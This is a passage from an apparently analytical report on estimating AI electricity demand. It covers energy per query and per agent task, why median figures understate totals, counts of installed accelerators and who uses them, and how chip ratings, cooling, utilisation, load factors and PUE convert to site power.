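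Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, examined his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a session he might send a dozen messages, each leading to about five tool calls, and every call carried a very long prompt. According to the programmer Willison's summary of the result, a day of heavy use takes as much electricity as about 4,400 typical queries, or one run of a dishwasher. At 0.3 Wh per query, that is 1.3 kWh.

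Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked the 1,138 prompts he typed into Claude Code over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East. Those prompts led to 3.2 billion tokens of processing, or about 2.8 million per prompt, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Estimates of the electricity used ranged from roughly 70 to 330 kWh, depending on how tokens were converted to electricity. At the published rates for chat prompts, the same number of prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

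Hausfather's range works out to 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. The IEA's estimate of 50 Wh is just below that, even though the IEA assumed only a handful of calls, so its errors may partly cancel out. Much of the spread depends on how much energy to assign to cached tokens, which the agent resends at every step but the server doesn't have to reprocess.

These records show token counts far more reliably than energy use, because neither user could measure electricity at the data centre. One of Hausfather's methods uses Couch's factors, which draw on Epoch AI's work, and another infers energy from prices, so agreement between Hausfather's and Couch's results is not independent confirmation. Both men were also heavy users, whereas Ostrovsky reports that more than 90% of Americans who use AI rely on free chatbots, which need little computing power for each reply.

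In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton proposes replacing energy per query with energy per completed task, which would include all the model calls, retries and tool use behind an answer. This would make comparisons between agents fairer. A forecaster would still need to know how many tasks of each kind people run, which companies don't publish.

### Why a median can't be multiplied

A median is the middle value when values are put in order, so it does not depend on how large the largest ones are. Suppose a service handles nine chat requests that use 0.3 Wh each and one reasoning query that uses 4 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, but the total is 6.7 Wh and the mean is 0.67 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten gives 3 Wh, less than half the energy used.

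If an agent task that uses 50 Wh replaces the reasoning query, the total rises to 52.7 Wh and the mean to 5.3 Wh, while the median is still 0.3 Wh. A company could therefore report a flat or falling median for years while its mean energy use per request grew many times over.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of Gemini prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts either involve many tokens or go to models running well below capacity. Their share varies a good deal over time, so a mean would be a poor guide to a typical user's energy use. The median is sensible for telling users about their own footprint, but a planner also has to supply power for the energy-intensive prompts.

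Google's method for calculating its median also hides some of the variation. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, rank the models by that average, and find the one that serves the middle prompt. The 0.24 Wh figure is that model's average. Models that use more energy per prompt affect which model is in the middle, but their own energy use isn't included in the figure. Google could publish an overall mean from the same data, since the method starts from the total energy and prompt count for each model.

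In the Microsoft study, Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. Before their fleet allowances, the mean is about 0.56 Wh and the median is 0.31 Wh. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the average including the allowances rises to 1.7 Wh. The IEA describes 1 Wh as a "generous" average for a mix that includes heavier work, but on these numbers it would already be too low with that share of long queries.

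### What an institution would miss

In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) estimate how large this error could be for a university. Their model calculates the energy of a single request from the lengths of its prompt and reply, then adds up a year of requests from students and staff.

Nobody outside the companies knows the design of the leading commercial models, so Garland and Heneghan use four stand-ins based on large open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. They assume servers with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, an updated H100 with more memory. They set one efficiency factor using six of Nvidia's published speed tests, then predict the results of 13 others. Twelve of the predictions are within a factor of two. This is a useful check on speed, but it doesn't test the power draw or the mix of requests.

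The table shows the energy they calculate for six types of request.

| Type of request | Median | Mean | 95% of requests use less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Long document | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh | 1.04 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh | 1.70 Wh |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh | 2.75 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh | 5.30 Wh |
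| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh | 20.45 Wh |
| All requests | 0.30 Wh | 0.80 Wh | 2.78 Wh |

Garland and Heneghan's median for all requests is close to the figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. They did not use those figures to adjust their model, and they call the match a reassuring plausibility check. The match with Microsoft's figure is weaker evidence than the other two, because they took their assumptions about server power, PUE and fleet overheads from Oviedo and colleagues, who produced that figure.

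The mean energy per request is 2.7 times the median. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests account for 58% of the electricity, and the top 1% alone for 23%.

The second part models a university with 20,000 students under present use and under a 2030 scenario in which agents do much of the work. A user's message can trigger further calls that the user never sees, so there are more calls than messages.

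| | 2026, observed use | 2030, high integration |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from users per year | 17.2 million | 64.6 million |
| Model calls per year | 19.4 million | 140.2 million |
| Calls per message | 1.13 | 2.17 |
| Average energy per call | 0.89 Wh | 2.05 Wh |
| Electricity per year | 17.3 MWh | 287.4 MWh |
| Median × messages | 5.1 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
| Underestimate | 3.4 times | 15 times |

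Hidden calls account for only a small part of the gap. In 2026 they contribute a factor of 1.13, while the difference between the average call and the median request contributes a factor of 3. In the 2030 scenario, these factors are 2.2 and 6.9. Agent calls use more energy because they include documents, tool results and earlier steps. This added context alone accounts for about 43% of the electricity in the 2030 scenario, and ordinary chat for about 2%.

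Using the mean instead of the median is a good correction for present use but not for 2030. Multiplying the number of calls by a mean of 0.80 Wh gives 89% of the electricity in the 2026 case but only 39% in the 2030 case, because the mean no longer fits once the mix of requests changes.

Many of the inputs are assumptions. Garland and Heneghan assume that each active user sends 10 to 50 messages a week in 2026, most likely 30. Measured data support this fairly well, with records from ChatGPT and two American universities showing averages of 26 to 49. They have no comparable data for the mix of tasks, the number of agent calls or the amount of added context. Raising the share of deep problem solving from 2% to 10%, the range they assume, and reducing chat to match would add about 0.4 Wh to the average request, half of the 0.80 Wh mean.

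The 2030 scenario is a stress test that assumes each active user sends 30 to 130 messages a week, most likely 80, and that a given request takes as much energy to serve as it does today. Its total is 42 MWh at the 5th percentile and 831 MWh at the 95th. The factor of 15 is therefore much less certain than the factor of 3.4, which also depends on the assumed mix of tasks. Both ratios might be quite different for a software company, where coding agents probably make up more of the work, or for a free chatbot with mostly short exchanges.

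The totals would be higher if the model included the electricity used by search engines, databases and the tools that agents operate, and if it didn't cap each request at 128,000 tokens. Garland and Heneghan warn against using their annual totals to infer peak demand on the grid. An agent can make its calls one after another or run many at the same time, and the annual total doesn't show which it did.

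## How many AI accelerators are there, and who uses them?

Analysts can estimate energy demand from accelerator sales without knowing how many tasks people run, because every request runs on one of these chips. Chipmakers don't publish full sales counts, but outsiders can infer them from reported revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. At recent growth rates, the total will pass 50 million around the end of 2026. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the total running at the end of 2025.

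### From revenue to chips

The 20 million comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerators that vendors have delivered since 2022. For Nvidia, the largest vendor, Epoch AI starts from the revenue the company reports each quarter for data-centre computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each generation's share of sales, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

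Epoch AI puts the price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, between $38,000 and $49,000, based on media reports and analysts' estimates. Sales of the chip between July and September 2025 brought in about $23.3 billion, which comes to 541,000 chips at a middle price of $43,000. The lowest price gives 612,000 chips and the highest gives 475,000. Epoch AI's 90% range is only a little wider, at 461,000 to 638,000, so most of the uncertainty in the number of chips comes from the price.

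Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is 15% below Huang's figure, perhaps because the model assumes prices that are too high or counts some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. When the chips are weighted by rated speed, the two errors partly cancel, and the model's total is about 7% below Huang's.

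The method is less reliable for Google, which buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI has to estimate how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from custom accelerators (about 65% in 2025), how much of that comes from Google (about 90%), and what Google pays per chip. It estimates the price from manufacturing costs and an assumed profit margin, which gives $9,800 to $14,700 for the TPU v7. One research firm's figure is $8,000.

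Recent figures fit this range. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026. If the 2025 shares still applied, about $9.8 billion of that was for TPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates third-quarter shipments at about 800,000 chips, which implies roughly $12,200 per chip. Epoch AI also works from Broadcom's revenue, so this shows only that the numbers are consistent.

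Amazon's Trainium2 shows how far off an estimate can be without revenue data. In January 2026 Epoch AI put deliveries at 2.5 million by the end of 2025, and said in a database note that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million. In February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed figure, but a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so the error added less than 4% to the world total.

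### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

A plain count of chips is of little use when one Blackwell has about eight times the rated speed of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Epoch AI therefore converts all chips to H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × rated speed of one chip ÷ rated speed of one H100

Rated speed means the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. The table shows the conversion for several chips, calculated from Epoch AI's data.

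| Chip | H100e per chip | Rated power | Rated watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 W | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 700 W | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 W | 475 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 W | 555 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 380 W | 410 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 W | 410 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 500 W | 740 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 W | 910 |

(Epoch AI uses the specifications of Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks, which is probably why the B200's rating is above the IEA's 1,000 W.)

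A million H100e could therefore have a rated chip power of 0.41 GW if the chips are TPU v7s, or 1.27 GW if they are A100s. A planner can't convert H100e to megawatts without knowing the mix of chips, and the result still excludes power used by the rest of the server and the building.

The unit is also a poor measure of inference. Decode depends heavily on memory, which the conversion ignores, so a B300 counts the same as a B200 despite having 50% more memory. Epoch AI describes the conversion as most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. In November 2026 it introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Using H100e to estimate how many agent tasks the world's chips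 could run would therefore have missed much of that growth.

### How many are running?

Vendors shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, two-thirds of them from Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate held, vendors would sell another 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. Extrapolating the 2.6-fold growth in rated capacity gives almost the same total.

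The projected total for the end of 2026 depends on the growth rate used. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated growth at 3.3-fold a year, using data from 2022 onwards, which included the surge of 2023. At that rate, the total would be 60 million.

These are totals for chips sold. Chipmakers book revenue around delivery, but the chips may then spend weeks or months in storage, in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI estimates how many chips were running at the end of 2025 from the number vendors had sold one or two quarters earlier. The second row of the table applies the same method to the projection above.

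| | Sold | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 16 million | 12 million |
| End of 2026, projected | 53 million H100e | 42 million | 33 million |

Each quarter of delay reduces the total by about a fifth, because so many of the chips are new. There is little direct evidence of how long the delay is. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that overheating racks held up many Blackwell installations for months in early 2025, and it assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters.

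Applying a typical lag to every chip can also mislead when some chips take much longer than others to start running. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold, and the rest start immediately. If total sales triple every year, 56% of all chips sold would be running. Assuming a one-year lag for every chip would give only 33%.

The lag matters a lot when comparing chip sales with the electricity data centres use today. It matters much less when planning a substation due in 2031, because nearly all the chips now in warehouses will be running long before then.

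### Retired, smuggled and uncounted chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, but this has little effect on its estimate of computing power. Sales recorded in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e, so the total at the end of 2025 would fall by 8% if all those chips had been retired. The effect on electrical power is somewhat larger, because older chips need more watts for the same speed. The chips sold in 2022 and 2023 have a combined rating of about 1.4 GW, up to 14% of the "over 10 GW" that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave for all chips sold by the explorer's launch in January 2026.

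Smuggling and resale change where chips draw power but not the world total, because the vendor has already booked the sale. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Ten per cent of the 2025 total would be 2 million H100e. The newsletter chipbriefing estimates in *Weekly* that Chinese companies held only about 1.16 million at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's database, Huawei's Ascend chips and the Nvidia models designed for legal sale in China total about 1.1 million, so smuggled chips can account for little of the lower estimate. The two estimates may differ because of smuggling, purchases in 2026, or counting chips by location rather than by owner.

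Epoch AI's total is slightly too low because it leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, though both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon. Epoch AI is also unsure how many older Amazon chips there are, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to a million. These chips are so slow by current standards that even a million would provide only about a fifth of the computing power in Amazon's own chips.

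### Who uses the chips?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Ownership does not reliably show who uses the chips or for what purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, while Google and Meta use many of their own for advertising, content recommendations and other services. Google also rents chips to other companies.

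OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Its capacity was 0.2 GW in December 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, and it estimated 1.9 GW for December 2025. To turn gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, with a short delay. By the end of 2025 that works out at about one and a half Hopper chips for every Blackwell. A Hopper chip needs about 1,450 W of IT power, including its share of the server and network, and a Blackwell about 2,090 W. One megawatt of this mix provides about 945 H100e, so

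1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW = 1.8 million H100e.

The full model, which also includes some A100s and allows for errors in the inputs, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The conversion depends on whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they refer to IT power. If they refer to facility power, OpenAI had just over a million H100e. Spending data support the higher estimate, which assumes IT power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

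For the other developers, Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% range) | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million H100e | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's chips and an estimated share |
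| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | Company statements about two sites |

The Anthropic estimate starts from an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported spending on computing was only 42% of OpenAI's, but it may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper to rent. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic probably has to itself, had about 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million is plausible.

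The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips among departments. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips at 32 to 67% and describes parts of the estimate as guesswork. This uncertainty doesn't affect estimates of electricity demand much, since the chips draw power whichever department uses them.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. If the lag were two quarters, only 12 million would have been running, and the share would be 51%. But Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, and adjusting for that lowers the share to about 47%. The five therefore probably used less than half, though the margin is small under the longer lag.

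The rest of the chips run recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models and language models from smaller developers. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its inference capacity was then around 0.9 million H100e, or 5–6% of the 16 million. An estimate based on ChatGPT queries, even with a perfect count, would cover only a small part of the electricity that AI chips use.

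The leaders' share has probably grown since. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. If both quadrupled their H100e during 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, their combined share of running chips would rise from 18% to about 28%.

Some of this growth adds nothing to electricity demand. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. The deal moved computing capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without changing which chips the local grid had to supply.

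### Estimates from satellite images and permits

Sales figures don't show where the chips are, so Epoch AI studies individual data centres using satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites have rows of cooling units outdoors. Epoch AI uses the type and number of these units, and the number and size of their fans, to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and from that its IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

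Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the method doesn't work on them.

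The method estimates megawatts more reliably than chip counts. Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a site uses from its own data on who bought which chips, so any errors in that data also affect the counts. The type of chip makes a large difference to how much computing power a site gets per megawatt. Amazon's Indiana campus has 26% more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but 20% less computing power, because it runs on Trainium chips.

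By late November 2026, the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's running AI computing power in early December, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW. Sites of that size are harder to find but still large enough to affect a local substation.

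The 46% coverage figure also gives a rough check on the 2026 projection. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power. If the others are similar, the 99 sites hold about 17 million H100e. Dividing by 46% gives about 37 million running worldwide in early December. The projected sales, with a one-quarter lag, give about 39 million for the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used its sales database to calculate the 46%. The uncertainty in coverage also means the worldwide total could be anywhere from 22 to 57 million.

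## How much power does an installed accelerator draw?

An Nvidia H100 has a rated power of 700 W, but each one can add about 2 kW to a data centre's peak demand. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling make up the difference. The chip draws well under 700 W for much of the time. An estimate of a site's power therefore has to account for both the equipment around the chip and how heavily the chip is used.

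### From the chip to the site

Epoch AI has calculated the first correction for the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The table applies Epoch AI's multipliers to one chip rated at 1,200 W. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a paper on estimating GPU power, gives this rating for the GB200.

| Equipment | Multiplier | Total so far | Share of the site's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | – | 1,200 W | 41% |
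| Rest of the server (processors, memory, links) | 1.53 | 1,840 W | 22% |
| Network switches and management machines | 1.14 | 2,090 W | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and conversion losses | 1.4 | 2,930 W | 29% |

The multipliers combine to 2.44, so GPUs draw about 40% of a site's peak power. At the server stage, 72 chips need 132 kW, close to the IEA's figure of 130 kW for a Blackwell rack.

A rack of eight servers, each with eight 700 W GPUs, would need 82 kW at 10.2 kW a server, the maximum for Nvidia's own design. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on managing AI data centres, puts such a rack at about 45 kW before networking and cooling, but that figure counts only the GPUs and omits the rest of each server.

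Some power is lost as heat before it reaches the chip. Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, used measured efficiency curves to calculate how much power remains after a rack's 240-volt supply is converted to the roughly 1 volt that a chip needs. The result was 91% under a steady load and 89% under a load that rises and falls once a second. PUE normally doesn't reflect these losses because they occur inside the computing equipment.

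### The 2.5 multiplier and the 30 GW estimate

To estimate how much power all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need, Epoch AI multiplies their rated power by 2.5, a rounded figure that also comes from GB200 NVL72 systems. The ratings add up to about 11.8 GW, so

11.8 GW × 2.5 = 29.5 GW, or about 30 GW of facility power.

The 30 GW estimate is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. It assumes that every chip sold is running at its full rating at once, but many of the newest chips were still waiting to be installed at the end of 2025. It also includes some extrapolated sales for the last quarter. The estimate is best read as the capacity the chips would need, and their actual draw was certainly lower.

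The multiplier depends on the chip. Nvidia's eight-H100 server has a maximum power draw of 1.82 times its GPUs' combined rating, compared with 1.53 times for the GB200 rack. With the same allowances for network and cooling, the full multiplier for the H100 server is 2.9. If all 11.8 GW of chips were in such servers, the total would be 34 GW.

The multiplier for custom chips is largely guesswork. Smith and colleagues took the ratings of Nvidia-based servers from public specification sheets, but had to use estimates from Omdia, a market-research firm, for servers with Google, Amazon or AMD chips. A TPU server might need more or less supporting equipment per chip than a GB200 rack, and outsiders have little data to check the estimates against.

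The cooling allowance matters just as much. Epoch AI's 1.4 is the average of SemiAnalysis' 1.35 for AI data centres and the Uptime Institute's 1.44 for a sample of data centres above 30 MW that was not limited to AI. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's own database average 1.3, which would reduce the 30 GW to about 27 GW, and an allowance of 1.2 would reduce it to 25 GW. A lower allowance also helps explain why Chung and colleagues attribute 50–70% of a data centre's power to accelerators. With Epoch AI's other multipliers and a PUE of 1.1, the share is 52%.

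### What the chip is doing

A chip reaches its rated power only when its arithmetic units are constantly busy. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) reports that H100s drew 668 W and 696 W in two stress tests. Serving a language model draws less power because memory limits decode. Moving data takes less power than arithmetic, even when the memory is working at full speed, according to *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (2026).

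Two papers on chip design measured accelerators drawing less than their rated power during decode. *RPU* (2026) reports that an H100 with small batches drew 90% of its rated power in prefill but 34% in decode. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), which compares accelerators from several makers, found 50–60% of rated power in decode with a small Llama model.

| State of an H100 | Share of rated power | Source |
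|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10% | Vercellino and colleagues |
| Idle | 20% | *The xPU-athalon* |
| Decode, small batches | 34% | *RPU* |
| Decode, Llama 3.1 8B | 50–60% | *The xPU-athalon* |
| Prefill | 90% | *RPU* |
| Stress test | 95–99% | Vercellino and colleagues |

These shares don't apply to every design. In the same comparison, the CS-3 from Cerebras, a maker of very large chips, drew 100% of its rated power in both prefill and decode, and 80% when idle.

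A chip can also be reserved for a job and do almost nothing. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) took readings every second on a large university cluster. This state accounted for 19.7% of the chips' time on jobs and 10.7% of the energy. That implies chips in this state drew about half as much power as during the rest of the job, far more than a chip with no work at all.

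Sources define "utilisation" differently, so a figure from one can't simply go into another's formula. Vercellino and colleagues mean the share of servers running something. Smith and colleagues mean average computing intensity as a share of the maximum. *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* defines it as power draw as a share of rated power. A chip during decode counts as fully used by the first definition and perhaps half used by the last.

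Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released the largest public record of chip use, which covers 155,410 GPUs over 185 days. Nearly all the chips were allocated to jobs, but their reported utilisation was low. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) reconstructs the fleet's power from these data. Li assumes that a chip serving live requests draws at least 43% of its rated power, however low its reported utilisation, because decode keeps the memory busy. The data contain no power readings, so the assumption can't be checked against them.

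To get from utilisation to annual energy, Smith and colleagues use the formula

average power = busy power × U + idle power × (1 − U),

where U is utilisation. They put U at 80% for training servers and at just 20% for inference servers in 2030. Suppose a busy server draws 80% of its rating and an idle one 20%. An inference server then averages 32% of its rating over the year, and a training server 68%.

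With U at 20%, the inference result depends mostly on idle power. The estimate that idle servers draw 20% of their rating comes from laboratory measurements, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed it. Other industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% of the rating in commercial AI data centres, because operators may keep servers in a more active state to answer requests quickly. That would raise average power from 32% to 56% of the rating. Raising busy power from 80% to 90% would add only two percentage points.

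### Measurements for whole-site planning

Large operators rarely publish the power use of whole sites. Vercellino and colleagues, at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, instead measured individual servers and used the results to simulate data centres. Each server has four H100s rated at 700 W each and two AMD processors rated at 360 W each, for a total of 3,520 W excluding fans, memory and other parts. Monitoring software recorded the power of the GPUs and processors ten times a second, with an error of about 5% for the GPUs.

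The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B (adapted the trained model to a new task) and trained the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on up to 16 servers. For inference, they ran Llama 3 70B on one server and sent it coding and conversation prompts at different rates.

Inference power rose quickly with the request rate and then levelled off. Under steady traffic it reached about 2.8 kW, or 80% of the rating, at 25 prompts a second. In tests with a fixed set of 1,000 prompts it levelled off at about 2.9 kW. Sending requests even faster made users wait longer but hardly changed the power. Power varied much more during image training, when 16 servers with a combined rating of 56 kW drew between 12 and 48 kW.

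The simulated inference site has 284 of these servers, with a combined rating of 1 MW. Requests follow traffic patterns that Microsoft published for its Azure cloud service, and a limit on requests per server keeps response times below about ten seconds. The table shows a year of operation at four levels of use. Load factors are calculated from the peak-to-average ratios in the study.

| Average share of servers in use | Mean power | Peak power | Load factor | Requests turned away |
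|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 MW | 0.46 MW | 56% | None |
| 40% | 0.39 MW | 0.80 MW | 49% | None |
| 60% | 0.53 MW | 0.80 MW | 66% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.66 MW | 0.80 MW | 83% | 15% |

Even with every server in use, the site peaked at 80% of its rated IT power. A simulated 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning peaked at 73%. Vercellino and colleagues suggest that operators might be able to install smaller transformers and other upstream equipment if sites consistently stay below their ratings.

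The inference result has some independent support from a 2024 study of cloud data centres by Patel, Choukse and colleagues, cited by Vercellino and colleagues, which found that inference left about 21% of the power limit unused. In the same study, training left only about 3% unused, so the 73% peak is a risky basis for sizing a large training site. The Llama fine-tuning runs processed one example per GPU at a time and kept moving data to and from CPU memory, which left the GPUs waiting. A developer training a frontier model would try hard to avoid such waits.

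For inference, the 80% looks higher than the 70% of rated server power that Oviedo and colleagues assume. In watts, it is lower:

| | Oviedo and colleagues | Vercellino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rated server power per H100 | 1,275 W | 880 W |
| Share drawn when busy | 70% (assumed) | 80% (measured) |
| Power per H100 when busy | About 890 W | About 700 W |
| Parts included | Whole server | GPUs and processors only |

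Fans, memory, network cards and power-supply losses could plausibly account for the gap of about 190 W per GPU, in which case the two figures agree. Applying the measured 80% to the 10.2 kW rating of a full server would give about 1,020 W per GPU, which is probably too high. Oviedo and colleagues allow for a range of 40–90%, which includes both results. The measurements cover only one model on one type of chip, and a mixture-of-experts model spread across a Blackwell rack may behave differently.

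### Load factors

Some grid modellers assume that data centres run at close to full capacity. In *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads*, Lee, Agustin and colleagues (2026) use a model based on the Texas grid. They give data centres a load factor of 90%, the top of the IEA's range of 75–90%, and hold the load constant all year.

Li's reconstruction of the Alibaba fleet gives 82%. The figure would have been higher for a fleet of constant size, because this fleet's power grew by 39% between the first and last weeks and peaked late in the period. The 82% is well above most of the simulated inference results, probably because Alibaba's chips also do training and other work, and because nearly all of them stay allocated. In the simulation, a server with no requests drops to 420 W, or 12% of its rating.

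The simulation suggests that a site devoted to live inference would have difficulty reaching a 90% load factor. The simulated site reached 83% only when it rejected 15% of requests, which few commercial operators would accept. An operator could raise the load factor by using quiet hours for work that can wait.

Average power use is a much smaller share of data-centre capacity than of peak demand. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the AI-oriented data centres in its inventory, which had 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024, used 57.2 TWh, or 47% of capacity on average. Its formula multiplies capacity by a load factor and by a second factor for new sites that are still filling up. A site that takes three years to fill, for example, has a third of its eventual load in the first year. The 47% would therefore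 be too low for a mature site.

| Load factor | Annual energy of a site that peaks at 1 GW | Peak of a site that uses 5.3 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 TWh | 1.20 GW |
| 60% | 5.3 TWh | 1.00 GW |
| 75% | 6.6 TWh | 0.80 GW |
| 82% | 7.2 TWh | 0.73 GW |
| 90% | 7.9 TWh | 0.67 GW |

If a site has a known peak of 1 GW, assuming that it draws 90% of peak on average when it actually draws 60% overestimates its annual energy use by 2.6 TWh, or 50%. When a planner instead estimates the peak from annual energy, the same mistake makes the estimate a third too low.

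### PUE over a year and at the peak

The IEA puts PUE at 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones, a range wide enough to cause large errors in a national estimate. Smith and colleagues put the American average at 1.55 in 2018 and 1.45 in 2024, and expect 1.36 by 2030. Most of the improvement comes from the growing share of AI servers in liquid-cooled buildings. For sites with AI equipment, they expect almost no change from the 2024 average of 1.145.

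These annual averages are suitable for estimating annual energy use, but a grid connection has to meet demand in the hottest hours. Epoch AI's "peak" PUE of 1.4 is slightly different, since it describes a site with its computers at full load, whatever the weather. For a site that averages 1.145, using 1.4 all year would overstate energy use by 22%, while using 1.145 for the peak would understate demand by 18% if the PUE is then 1.4.

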